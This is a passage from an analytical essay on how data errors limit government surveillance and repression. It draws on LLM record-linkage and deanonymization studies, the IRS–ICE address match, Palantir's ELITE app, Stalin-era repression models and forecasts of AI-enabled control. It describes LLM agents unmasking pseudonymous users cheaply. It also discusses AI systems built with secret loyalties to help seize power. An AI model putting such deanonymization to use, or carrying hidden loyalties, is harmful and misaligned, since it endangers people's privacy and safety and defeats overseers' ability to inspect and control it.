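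Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, using 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources in 45 jurisdictions. Analysts at OpenSanctions, which combines these sources into one database, had judged whether the records matched in about two-thirds of the pairs, and the labels for the rest were derived automatically from those judgements. OpenSanctions' own rule-based program found 99.4% of the true matches, but only 84.5% of the pairs it joined were right. A version of DeepSeek small enough to run on an organisation's own computers found 97.9% of the matches, and 98.6% of the pairs it joined were right. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score, which combines these two measures, of 99.0%, compared with 91.3% for the rules.

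The gain is larger than the F1 scores suggest. The published figures imply that the rules wrongly joined about 61% of the pairs that did not match, compared with under 5% for the DeepSeek model. The pairs were difficult because an earlier step had removed records with nothing obvious in common. In one pair, two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed people had the same name but different national identity numbers and fathers, and the rules gave them a score of 0.98 out of 1.

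However, about 77% of the pairs in the test were true matches. If only one in ten had been, the same DeepSeek model's precision would have been about 70%. Models also had trouble with names written in two scripts, such as Latin and Arabic, so they may miss links for some foreigners more often than for other people. Smith and colleagues concluded that performance at comparing pairs was approaching a practical limit. They did not test what happens when people disguise their identity.

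### Finding the people behind pseudonyms

Language models can also link accounts whose owners never gave a name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a program that summarises what a person has written, searches for similar profiles, reasons about the closest ones and rates its confidence in the best match. It can abstain if no candidate matches well enough.

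To know the right answers, the researchers used members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. They also split the posts of individual Reddit users into two profiles and asked the program to reunite them. The table gives the share of people the program found when it was strict enough to be right 99% of the time:

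| Task | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's film comments across forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier posts to later ones | 10,000 | near 0% | about 33% |

The program found people far more often when they had revealed more. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of the film fans who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

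In another test, an AI agent searched the web for the names of 338 Hacker News members. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. A skilled investigator might have needed hours for each person using the same kinds of clues, so the agent mainly made identification cheaper.

Lermen and colleagues also examined the base-rate problem. They estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match among the candidates, a program could still find at least 9% of the matches with 90% precision by declining to name a match in almost every case. That would be enough for a government that wanted to identify a few of its anonymous critics, but not for one that wanted to identify all of them.

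These tests probably overstate how many people the program would find in practice, because someone who publicly links two accounts is not trying hard to hide. Recall also falls as the number of candidates grows. At 90% precision, it fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and a rough extrapolation to 100 million gives 27%.

### Errors that better matching leaves in place

A record can harm the wrong person, or harm someone for the wrong reason, in three ways, and AI does not help equally with all of them:

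| Error | Example | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| The system joins records of different people | A stranger's debt in a credit file | Compare more details and abstain when in doubt |
| The source has a fact wrong | An old record that lists a naturalised citizen as a foreigner | Correct it, if another source has the right fact |
| The label does not measure what it claims to | A gang label based on tattoos | Very little, since the record may be accurate |

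AI can correct a wrong fact only if the correct information exists somewhere the program is allowed to search. For example, a program with access to Texas's driving-licence files could have cleared hundreds of the voters whom SAVE flagged. But if no court had reported the outcome of an arrest and the papers no longer existed, the program could not have found that outcome.

Even with several sources, a program can count copies of the same record as independent evidence. Suppose that each independent source listing an address multiplies the odds that the address is right by five. Three independent sources would multiply the odds by 125. But if two of the three copied the first, they add no evidence, and the correct figure is five. Commercial data firms and government agencies often obtain data from one another, so a program needs information about where an entry came from as well as how many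 times it appears.

Labels are harder to correct because there is often no better record to check them against. A model trained on flawed labels will learn to reproduce their errors. This may have happened with Lavender, because the people who trained it counted civil defence workers as militants.

### How one wrong link spreads

Suppose a program has correctly grouped ten records about one man and ten about another man with the same name. It then wrongly links one record from each group. Many systems apply the rule that if record A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, so they would assign all 20 records to one person. One wrong link has produced 10 × 10 = 100 false pairs. Each man appears to have the other's addresses, relatives and arrests, and further errors become more likely because a new record can match the details of either man.

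When the OpenSanctions database merges two records of a person, it also merges the records attached to them, such as two entries for the same political post. This saves work if the first merge is right, but if it is wrong, the error spreads without anyone making another decision. Tests that score each pair of records separately do not measure this spread. OpenSanctions logs each judgement so that its analysts can revisit it, which makes a merge easier to undo than in a system that stores only the combined profile.

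A model's guesses can enter a profile too. The program that searched for Hacker News members first wrote summaries that mixed facts the person had stated with the model's inferences. In the film test, a model estimated most of the ratings from the tone of a comment. The researchers could tolerate wrong guesses because they knew the right answers. In a government database, an inferred country of birth might look the same as one from a birth certificate, and another program could then treat it as independent evidence.

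The immigration agency ICE already stores some text written by a language model. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, the model adds a summary to tips from the public to give analysts an overview before they read the details. If the summary stated a caller's suspicion as fact, an analyst who read the whole tip could notice the error, but someone who later saw only the summary could not.

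### The tax agency's search for 1.28 million people

In April 2025 the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), agreed to give ICE the addresses of people under criminal investigation, including for staying in the country after a final deportation order. In June ICE sent 1.28 million records. The IRS returned addresses for 47,289, or 3.7%.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, examined the match. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), ICE's data had no uniform format. An address might be in a single field and lack a street or city, and a first-name field could hold two names or just an initial. The IRS program looked for taxpayers by identification number and name, or by an exact match of name and address if ICE had given no number.

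This was too strict in some cases and too lax in others. The program did not match "AVENUE" with "AVE", or "JOHN MICHAEL" with "JOHNMICHAEL". To check whether ICE had supplied an address at all, it only looked for a five- or nine-digit number that could be a postal code. It therefore accepted entries that said the person had refused to give an address, as long as they ended in an invented code such as 99999. It also accepted addresses without a postal code if the house number had five digits.

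The IRS estimated that fewer than 5% of the records it disclosed, or about 2,300, were disclosed using an incomplete or insufficient address. TaxProf Blog (2026) warned that some of them might contain the wrong person's address, but nobody has published how many did. These faulty disclosures were not necessarily faulty matches, because a request with an invented postal code could still lead to the right taxpayer if it included the right taxpayer number.

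The low match rate is also hard to interpret. TIGTA did not count how many matches the program missed because of spelling and formatting. Many people in ICE's file may never have filed a tax return, or may have stopped years ago, and no matching program could have found a current address for them. A language model would have handled "AVENUE" and the missing addresses easily, but so would much older software that standardizes addresses.

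The courts restricted ICE more than the bad matching did. In November 2025 a federal judge barred the IRS from sharing more data unless it strictly complied with the tax secrecy law. In February 2026 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken federal law "approximately 42,695 times", according to FedScoop, which was the number of addresses it had disclosed by matching taxpayer numbers, about 90% of the total. But in a separate case that month, an appeals court upheld a refusal to block the data-sharing agreement.

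ICE has said that it will not use the data while the lawsuits continue. The IRS told the department about the faulty disclosures only in January 2026, more than five months after sending the addresses. If ICE had used the addresses immediately, the warning would have come too late for anyone agents had already sought at a wrong address.

### Palantir's address scores

ICE has obtained other addresses through tools built by Palantir, a data-analysis company. Fortune (2026) reported a $30 million contract through 2027 for the ImmigrationOS platform. A related app, Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), shows possible deportation targets on a map. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed the app in January 2026 and reported that it draws addresses from the federal health department, among other sources.

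Selecting a person in the app opens a dossier with details such as a photograph, date of birth, and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for the person's current address. Officers can also draw a line around a neighbourhood and get a list of everyone the app places inside it, according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*.

Medicaid officials improperly shared data on millions of people with ICE, which passed it to Palantir, according to court filings described in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026). Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, who have a reason to give it an address where they can receive letters.

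The department describes ELITE more narrowly. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, another entry in its AI inventory, states that language models only extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. It adds that officers check the results and that the addresses are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The department therefore decided that the system was not "high-impact", a category that requires more safeguards. This description may be accurate for the language models but leave out most of what officers do with the map.

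ELITE's confidence score rates where someone lives, not whether the government may deport them. Suppose an address has an 80% chance of being current, and the record has a 75% chance of both belonging to the right person and giving their current legal status correctly. If the two are independent, officers who go to the address have only a 60% chance of finding the home of someone they may deport. It is also not known whether 80% of the addresses that score 80 are correct. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found no public information on ELITE's accuracy, its exact sources or the human checks on its results.

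The best evidence comes from a lawsuit over warrantless arrests in Oregon. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that in February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai cited an officer's testimony that leads from ICE's ELITE app were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". The app marked people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, including by people who had since become citizens. The testimony is notable because it came from the government's side, but it is one officer's assessment and does not give an error rate.

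Officers used the app despite inaccurate leads. An ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. In Woodburn, officers watched an apartment complex that one of them had called "target rich". They saw a man get into a van, found that its registered owner was on a target list and followed it without confirming who was driving.

For this kind of operation, the data only has to identify the right neighbourhood. If the app places 200 people in an apartment complex and is right about 30% of them, officers can still expect to find 60 targets there. The mistakes harm neighbours whom officers stop along the way. Kasubhai's preliminary order did restrict the officers. It found that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests without assessing whether each person was likely to flee before officers could get a warrant.

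Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that the ELITE app is now standard on deportation officers' phones. The government has not published the privacy assessment that the law requires. The notice and verification rules of the 1988 law on computer matching might also apply, but Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues judged that too little is public to tell.

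### Will the data soon be good enough?

There is a serious case that data quality will soon stop limiting what these agencies can do. Earlier operators often knew that their hits were unreliable but lacked the staff to check them. At the deanonymisation study's cost of $1 to $4 per person, an AI agent could investigate all 1.28 million people in ICE's file for $1.3 million to $5.1 million. That is less than a fifth of the price of the ImmigrationOS contract. The tasks differ, so the real cost might be several times higher, but that could still be affordable.

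The agent could look for a newer address, notice a naturalisation certificate and abstain if the evidence conflicted. Models are also improving quickly. In the LinkedIn test, giving one model more time to reason raised the share of people it found at 99% precision from 36% to 45%, and newer models now outperform those in the study. Agencies are also correcting their own records, including millions of entries that the Social Security Administration corrected in 2026. An operator with all these improvements would have fewer wrong leads and miss fewer people.

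This case is convincing for linkage errors. An agency that pays for good software and lets it leave uncertain cases undecided should be able to reduce false matches to a small fraction of what older systems produced. Some will remain because some people leave too few records to tell them apart, and even a 1% error rate across a million matches would mean 10,000 people wrongly matched. People can also supply false details to avoid detection, and the main tests did not cover this.

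The case is weaker for other errors, because an agency won't spend money looking for the right answer unless it wants it. The IRS could have fixed its address matching with ordinary software, but it released the data first and found the fault after inspectors raised it. ICE gave its officers a map with leads that one officer considered inaccurate. An AI agent that checked each lead would have removed some naturalised citizens from the map, but this would have left officers with fewer people to pursue when their superiors wanted eight arrests a day.

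Better linkage would not help where the rule is wrong. Even if a program had matched every Australian's tax record to the right benefit claim, Robodebt would still have charged people money they did not owe.

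## When errors limited control and when they did not

Some errors will remain even with better software, so it matters whether they weaken the operator. The table compares the main cases. Where no general figure exists for how long errors take to correct, it gives a well-documented example.

| System | Main error | Who bore most of the cost | Who had to prove what | Redress | Time to correction | Did it survive? |
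|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal histories | Missing outcomes of arrests | People whose cases ended in their favour, and some prosecutors | The person, that the agency had breached its duty | Lawsuits, often unrealistic | Decades, and still incomplete in 2012 | Yes |
| Massachusetts bank match | Other people's accounts and exempt savings | Welfare recipients | The recipient, that the money was someone else's or did not count | Hearings and lawsuits | About three years | Yes, with more checks |
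| Credit reports | Other people's debts | Borrowers | The borrower had to object, then the companies had to verify the debt | Disputes and lawsuits | Normally 30 days, if the dispute succeeded | Yes |
| US terrorist watchlist | Outdated or unsupported suspicion | Travellers, mostly foreigners | The traveller, usually against secret evidence | Limited, and better for Americans | More than nine years for Rahinah Ibrahim | Yes, and it grew |
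| London's Gangs Matrix | Low-risk people on a list of dangerous ones | The people listed | Police did not have to prove the label | A regulator and a lawsuit | About five years from the regulator's notice to closure | No, but police introduced another system |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Honest mistakes treated as fraud | Benefit claimants | The claimant, within 10 or 14 days | Appeals, then a review and lawsuits | 22 months to stop, almost four years to finish the review | The software did, but automatic fraud findings stopped |
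| Robodebt | Annual pay spread evenly over the year | Recipients, and later taxpayers | The recipient, with old payslips | Tribunal appeals and lawsuits | Five years from the first legal warning | No |
| SAVE voter checks | Outdated citizenship records | Naturalised citizens | The voter, where officials did not check first | Proof of citizenship, then reinstatement | Eight months in Texas | Yes, while a lawsuit continues |
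| US police face searches | Lookalikes | People wrongly arrested, and some cities | Police needed other evidence but sometimes arrested without it | Lawsuits | From 11 hours to six months in custody | Yes |
| Xinjiang's police platform | Harmless conduct treated as a threat | Detainees and their families | The detainee, that the suspicion was unfounded | None known | None known | No sign that errors ended it |
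| Israel's Lavender | Non-militants on the target list | The people killed and their families | Officers often confirmed only that the target was male | None known | None known | Unclear |

Only Robodebt and the Gangs Matrix were shut down, both after lawsuits and outside investigations had shown that they were unlawful. Credit reporting companies, which have a legal deadline, corrected errors the fastest.

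These cases are not a representative sample, because auditors, lawyers and reporters tend to document systems that do a lot of harm. If an agency quietly drops a match because the results are useless, there may be no lawsuit or audit to record it. The table may therefore understate how often errors end a system early.

### Why wrong punishment can weaken deterrence

In 1986 the economist Ivan Png modelled how punishing innocent people makes a law less effective, because they gain less by obeying it. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, state the result as a condition. Let *c* be the share of rule-breakers whom the system catches, *w* the share of other people whom it wrongly flags, *f* the penalty and *g* the gain from breaking the rule. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will obey if

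(*c* − *w*) × *f* > *g*.

Suppose a benefit claimant could gain $1,000 by hiding income, and the penalty is $2,000. The agency catches 80% of cheats and wrongly penalises 10% of honest claimants. An honest claimant then loses $200 on average, while a cheat gains $1,000 but pays an average of $1,600 in penalties, for a net loss of $600. If the agency instead penalises 40% of honest claimants, an honest claimant loses $800 on average. Cheating is then the better choice, even though the agency still catches 80% of cheats.

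The condition depends on the share of innocent people the system flags, not on its precision, so the errors in the hypothetical search of ten million people would barely affect the incentive to obey. The same applies to SAVE if it wrongly flags about one voter in 10,000. Robodebt came closer to Png's case, because people with irregular pay could report it correctly every fortnight and still get a debt.

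Rizzolli and Stanca tested the idea on 48 students in Milan. Each student had €10 and could take another €10 from an anonymous partner, at the risk of a €10 fine. When the fines were free of errors, 29% stole. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole, and when half the honest students had to pay it, 87% did. In a second experiment with 144 students, the theft rates with these two errors were 75% and 92%. Both kinds of error encouraged theft, and fining the innocent did so slightly more. But a 50% error rate is far higher than in most real systems, and students playing for €10 may not behave like people who risk prison.

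In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, Lando (2004) objected that Png's argument applies only to mistakes about what someone did. If a speed camera overestimates a careful driver's speed, driving carefully becomes less worthwhile. If it misreads another car's number plate as the careful driver's, the driver gets a fine that driving fast would have made no less likely, so driving carefully is as worthwhile as before. Linkage errors can therefore ruin lives without weakening deterrence much. Terry Dean Rogan, Raulinea Howard and Robert Williams were all victims of mistaken identity, and obeying the law more carefully would not have protected them.

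Mistaken identity can also let the real offender escape, but Lando expected this effect to be small. Even if one offence in ten led to a wrongful conviction, and correcting the mistake led police to the real offender 30% of the time, an offender's risk of punishment would rise by only three percentage points.

Rizzolli and Stanca also cite the economist Isaac Ehrlich's objection that an undiscovered wrongful conviction can strengthen deterrence. If the public believes the convicted person is guilty, the conviction looks like proof that the system catches offenders.

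### Rival powers and misinformed rulers

Png's citizens can only obey or disobey, but in a civil war they may also be able to change sides. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (2004), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that violence is often counterproductive when it targets people for belonging to a group, whatever they have done as individuals. According to his later book, *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, civilians shift towards the side that can best guarantee their security. Armed groups use such violence anyway because it takes far fewer resources than finding out who has helped the enemy. The evidence on its effects is mixed. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* notes that many studies found the violence harmed those who used it, while others found that it helped them.

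Most people in the table's cases had no rival power to turn to. Australians could not claim benefits from a competing welfare agency, and borrowers cannot take their files to another credit bureau. In Gaza there was a rival, Hamas, and Kalyvas's argument would explain why one Israeli officer expected the bombing to help it recruit. The officer's prediction is not evidence that it did.

Bad data can also mislead the ruler. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their rulers' ideologies and fantasies. A program trained on officials' records will repeat what those officials believed or wanted their superiors to hear. If staff in Xinjiang arrested people at random to meet quotas, as one official said, a program trained on their records would have learned more about the quotas than about who was dangerous. A free press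 and elections give democracies more chances to notice such mistakes.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a related danger of dictatorship mathematically in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*. In the model, repression makes a ruler safer for now but gives him more to lose if he later falls. He therefore values loyalty in his subordinates more than competence, which makes a disastrous decision more likely. Choosing subordinates this way limits his judgement more than his power to coerce. A ruler who starts a losing war because of bad information may still have police who can detain anyone he names.

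Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2024) studied Stalin's army using more than 100 million Soviet personnel records from the Second World War. Soldiers from places with more repression before the war were less likely to shirk and more likely to fight to the death, but they received fewer decorations for personal bravery. The researchers concluded that repression had increased obedience but reduced initiative. They measured the amount of repression, not how many of its victims were innocent.

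### Why bad information can mean more victims

Stalin's archives also provide evidence for the rival claim that errors leave power intact. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, modelled a ruler who will face a successful revolt if enemies make up too large a share of the population. His secret police label people as enemies or not, but they make mistakes. He therefore has to kill or imprison enough of the labelled people to bring the share of real enemies down to a safe level:

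share of population removed = (*b* − *s*) / (precision − *s*),

where *b* is the share of enemies at the start and *s* the largest share he can safely tolerate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 citizens are enemies, and he can tolerate 5%:

| Chance that the police label a person correctly | People removed per 1,000 | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 58 | 5 |
| 90% | 111 | 56 |
| 80% | 194 | 134 |

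Worse information leads this ruler to remove more people. But errors also limit him, because each removal deprives him of something, such as a worker. In the model, better information makes repression more attractive compared with elections. Accurate files would therefore spare innocent people under a ruler already committed to repression, but they might lead another ruler to choose it.

Gregory and colleagues compared the model with three of Stalin's campaigns. In 1930 the police targeted richer peasants, whom they could identify by their land and livestock, and they executed or imprisoned about a third of the people they arrested. The targets of the mass operations of 1937 and 1938 were much vaguer, and in 1937 the police executed or imprisoned 85% of the people they arrested. They had collected far more information by then, including reports from some 500,000 informants, but much of the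 evidence came from torture or from people with something to gain. The original quota was about 269,000, and the campaign ended with about 767,000 sentences, half of them death sentences.

Stalin openly accepted the errors, telling citizens to report their suspicions even if they were right only 5% of the time. The 2011 version of the study, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, concluded that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies.

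Three campaigns in one country are too few to test the model statistically, and Gregory and colleagues claimed only that the facts were consistent with it. They also had to use the events they wanted to explain to infer how many enemies Stalin thought he had. Local police had their own reasons to exceed the quotas, since an official who seemed lenient could become a victim.

The third campaign, against ethnic minorities, fits less well than the researchers suggest. They rated the information behind it as extremely good, because internal passports listed people's nationality. But by their own account, police in the Perm region arrested 4,142 people in the operation against Germans, of whom only 390 were German. Even a correct passport entry did not show whether a person was disloyal.

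### Caution among citizens, discretion among officials

Errors can increase obedience when people are unsure what will get them into trouble. Lando explains that people may do more than the law requires when they can adjust their behaviour by degrees. For example, a driver who distrusts speed cameras may stay well below the limit. Xinjiang residents who did not know what was forbidden became guarded even with their families, though interviews with a few people cannot show how common this was. But if punishment has little to do with behaviour, caution stops helping. Self-censorship should therefore be strongest when people believe the system reacts to what they do but cannot tell which actions it reacts to.

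Officials can choose when to believe a system they know makes mistakes. US immigration officials reportedly treated a face match as definitive, although their own department described it as only a possible match. Australia's welfare department stopped using averaging for people who won appeals but kept it for everyone else. Discretion can also protect people, as when St. Louis's city election board did not change the status of voters flagged by SAVE.

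### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helped Chinese authorities suppress unrest. They used news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly three million government contracts for police purchases from facial recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases there rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much figures typically vary.

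Police bought more facial recognition where they had seen unrest, so simply comparing places with and without it would have been misleading. The researchers instead identified weather that made unrest more likely, then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more of the technology. A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. An equivalent increase in facial recognition and cameras together reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect.

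The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it passed only a lenient statistical test, which a technology with no effect would pass about one time in ten. Police purchases, unlike the weather, did not vary by chance, so something else about the places that bought more could have reduced unrest. The researchers looked at past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion, and none seemed to explain the result. Censorship could have hidden some events, but the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors may treat differently. Beraja and colleagues also warned against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

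The study supports the view that imperfect technology can increase control. It cannot show how much errors reduced that gain, because it did not measure how often the software was wrong or whom it led the police to stop. The result for cameras hints that accuracy mattered. If people had stayed at home only because they feared being watched, cameras alone should have been enough. The police seem instead to have gained from being able to identify people, although protesters may also have feared the cameras more once they knew about the software.

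### Conditions under which error limits power

Errors limit an operator most when it needs to find particular people. Bad leads hindered federal agents in Minnesota, for example, when they tried to build criminal cases against alleged noncitizen voters. By contrast, an immigration team with a daily arrest target only needed its map to lead it to the right neighbourhood. Spreading general fear does not require accuracy either, but it does require publicity. Stalin kept his mass arrests as secret as he could, so he was probably trying to remove enemies more than to frighten everyone else.

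Much also depends on what a wrong flag costs the operator. Suppose a correct notice brings an agency $1,000 and a wrong one costs it $500. Sending notices is then worthwhile only if precision is above a third:

500 / (1,000 + 500) = 33%.

Massachusetts would have lost money on these terms, since only about 31% of its termination notices were right. If an agency pays nothing for wrong notices, it gains as long as some notices are right. Robodebt's wrong notices even brought in money until the government had to return it. Fon and Schäfer (2007), in *State Liability for Wrongful Conviction*, argued that compensating wrongly convicted people can also reduce crime, because it restores the incentive to obey the law, although it may distort judges' decisions. Compensation restrains agencies less when it comes late. The court approved Robodebt's second settlement in 2026, more than six years after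 the scheme stopped, so the officials who ran it did not have to find the money in their own budgets.

Errors can also harm a government politically. In 1930 Soviet leaders objected when local officials seized the property of poor and middle peasants, whose support the leaders wanted. By the time of the mass operations, prosecutors were receiving 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month protesting that an arrested person was innocent, but the government did not set up a commission to examine them.

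Courts, journalists and voters can hold a government accountable for errors only if they learn of them, and even then they may not act. Robodebt continued for almost three years after the Australian press widely reported its mistakes, while tribunal decisions against it stayed out of public view. Voters may also tolerate errors that harm people with little political influence, such as the foreigners who make up more than 99% of the terrorist watchlist. If nobody can check the flags, errors may even look like successes, as the government's inflated count of noncitizen voters did for several weeks.

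Lavender shows that an operator may still be careless even when it needs to identify the right people. According to the officers, the Israeli army accepted the program's errors because checking each name would have taken analysts' time, whereas the army lost little more than the bomb in a wrong strike.

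## What forecasts of AI-enabled control assume about accuracy

Several recent writers expect AI to give rulers far tighter control over whole populations than systems like Robodebt or Xinjiang's police platform did. They seldom state how often the AI could be wrong before that control failed. The tolerable error rate varies even between claims by the same writer, because some claims require the AI to find the right people while others only require it to be cheap or obedient.

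### Finding the right people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the most demanding standard for accuracy in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that someone discovers an easy way for one person to destroy a city with common materials. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, so governments would have to stop these people before they acted. In the system he sketched for this, the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what they are doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police.

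Bostrom called for "extremely high reliability" without giving a figure, but his assumptions imply one. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people tries once to destroy a city, there are 8,000 attempts, and a system that stops 99.9% of them still leaves eight cities destroyed. To keep the expected loss below one city, the system must miss fewer than one attempt in 8,000. Bostrom also considered a weapon with which one person could destroy the world. For a 99% chance that none of the 8,000 attempts succeeds, the system could miss only about one in 800,000.

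He was more tolerant of false positives. He expected that if a few great cities were destroyed, there would be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, a precision of about 1%. Even that precision is hard to achieve when plotters are so rare, because it allows only 800,000 wrongful detentions worldwide, or one innocent person in 10,000.

False alerts that officers dismiss would mainly cost money. Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. If the AI wrongly flagged each person once a day and an officer needed two minutes to dismiss each alert, governments would need 33 million officers on eight-hour shifts every day. Paying $34,000 a year for each post would use up the whole $140 per person. At one false alert per person a year, governments would need only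 about 91,000 officers.

Bostrom was describing what survival might require, not predicting that anyone would build the system. He acknowledged in a note that such a project might have bugs that appear only after it has run normally for a while. The system would have so little room to miss plotters that one bug could defeat its purpose.

Dictators who want to arrest their opponents can tolerate more mistakes. In *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, a 2020 Foreign Affairs article, the political scientists Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright argued that digital tools help such rulers decide whom to arrest and so reduce their need for indiscriminate repression, which can provoke popular backlash and elite defections. If the tools often pick out the wrong people, the ruler loses this advantage. The article's evidence does not settle how well the tools work. Dictatorships that increased digital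 repression also tended to increase torture and killings of opponents, which Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright took as a sign of better targeting. But a government that felt threatened might have increased both without getting any better at finding its opponents.

### A picture of anyone's life

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made several claims about surveillance that need different levels of accuracy. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that powerful AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He was explaining why Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". The talks collapsed (Scott 2026, *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*), and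 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation, and its ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Assembling such a picture is mostly record linkage, which language models have already improved. The picture could still contain false entries from its sources, and officials could act on it anyway.

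Amodei's other claims are about things not stated in any record. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he thought that sufficiently powerful AI might produce a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never shown it in anything they say or do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warned that AI could use widely available information to infer "the innermost details of every citizen's life". A government can check an inferred address by visiting it, but has no similar way to check an inferred opinion.

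How useful such inferences are depends on how common the opinion or activity is. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, and its software detects 90% of the people it looks for but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else:

| People the government looks for | Number | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who disagree with it | 30 million | 27 million | 7 million | 79% |
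| Those organising protests | 10,000 | 9,000 | about 10 million | 0.09% |

The list of people who disagree is fairly accurate but has 34 million names. A government could not imprison them all, though it could refuse them passports or public jobs. The list of organisers is almost useless for making arrests.

Measuring the public mood is easier still, because the government does not need to know which flags are wrong. The software flags 34% of adults as disagreeing. If the government knows both error rates, it can recover the true share:

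(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 30%.

Amodei claims that AI could gauge public sentiment from billions of conversations, and that it could find pockets of disloyalty and stamp them out. The first task requires much less accuracy than the second. To learn the AI's error rates, though, a government would have to know what a sample of people really thought, and people who fear the government have a reason to lie.

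### Monitoring that only has to be cheap

By some accounts, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one spy for every 66 citizens. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues contrast this with Iraq under Saddam Hussein, where the ratio was one to 5,090. Most dictators could never recruit and train as many people as the Stasi did, but they can buy software and train a small group of officials to use it. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues add that once citizens assume someone is monitoring their messages and movements, they change their behaviour without the government having to use force.

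This effect can persist even if the monitoring makes many mistakes. People have to believe they are being monitored, and they need some reason to think caution will protect them, as deterrence also required in the earlier cases. The monitoring does not have to find every critic or describe anyone's life accurately.

Some of the measures in the article do not involve identifying anyone. In Cambodia in 2013, after a fraudulent election led to protests, an internet provider temporarily blocked Facebook and officials in one province closed more than 40 internet cafés. The government later set up a team to flag criticism online and took broad control of the telecommunications industry. According to the article, these steps helped reduce antigovernment protests from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. Iran shut down the internet across the country during protests in 2019, which a government can do even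 if its records are bad.

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues also report that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had significantly higher digital repression on average. But rich and well-organised governments may be harder to overthrow anyway, and better able to afford the technology. The comparison also cannot show how much finding individual opponents contributed to their survival, because it uses an overall level of digital repression.

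### Workers who never refuse

The forecast in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, hardly depends on accurate records, so wrong addresses in a police database would make little difference to it. The three argued that someone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, that cooperation might no longer be needed. A head of state could make the AI loyal to himself, someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. Any of these plans would fail if the AI disobeyed, could not do the work, or had a hidden loyalty that inspectors discovered in time.

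Amodei makes a similar argument about existing dictatorships. They need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. An army of autonomous drones might have no such limits.

Events in Iran suggest that obedience can matter more than surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) report in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but women continued to defy it. The cameras also did not stop millions of people from joining an uprising in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. It could do this without identifying the people being shot, but it needed forces who were willing to shoot them.

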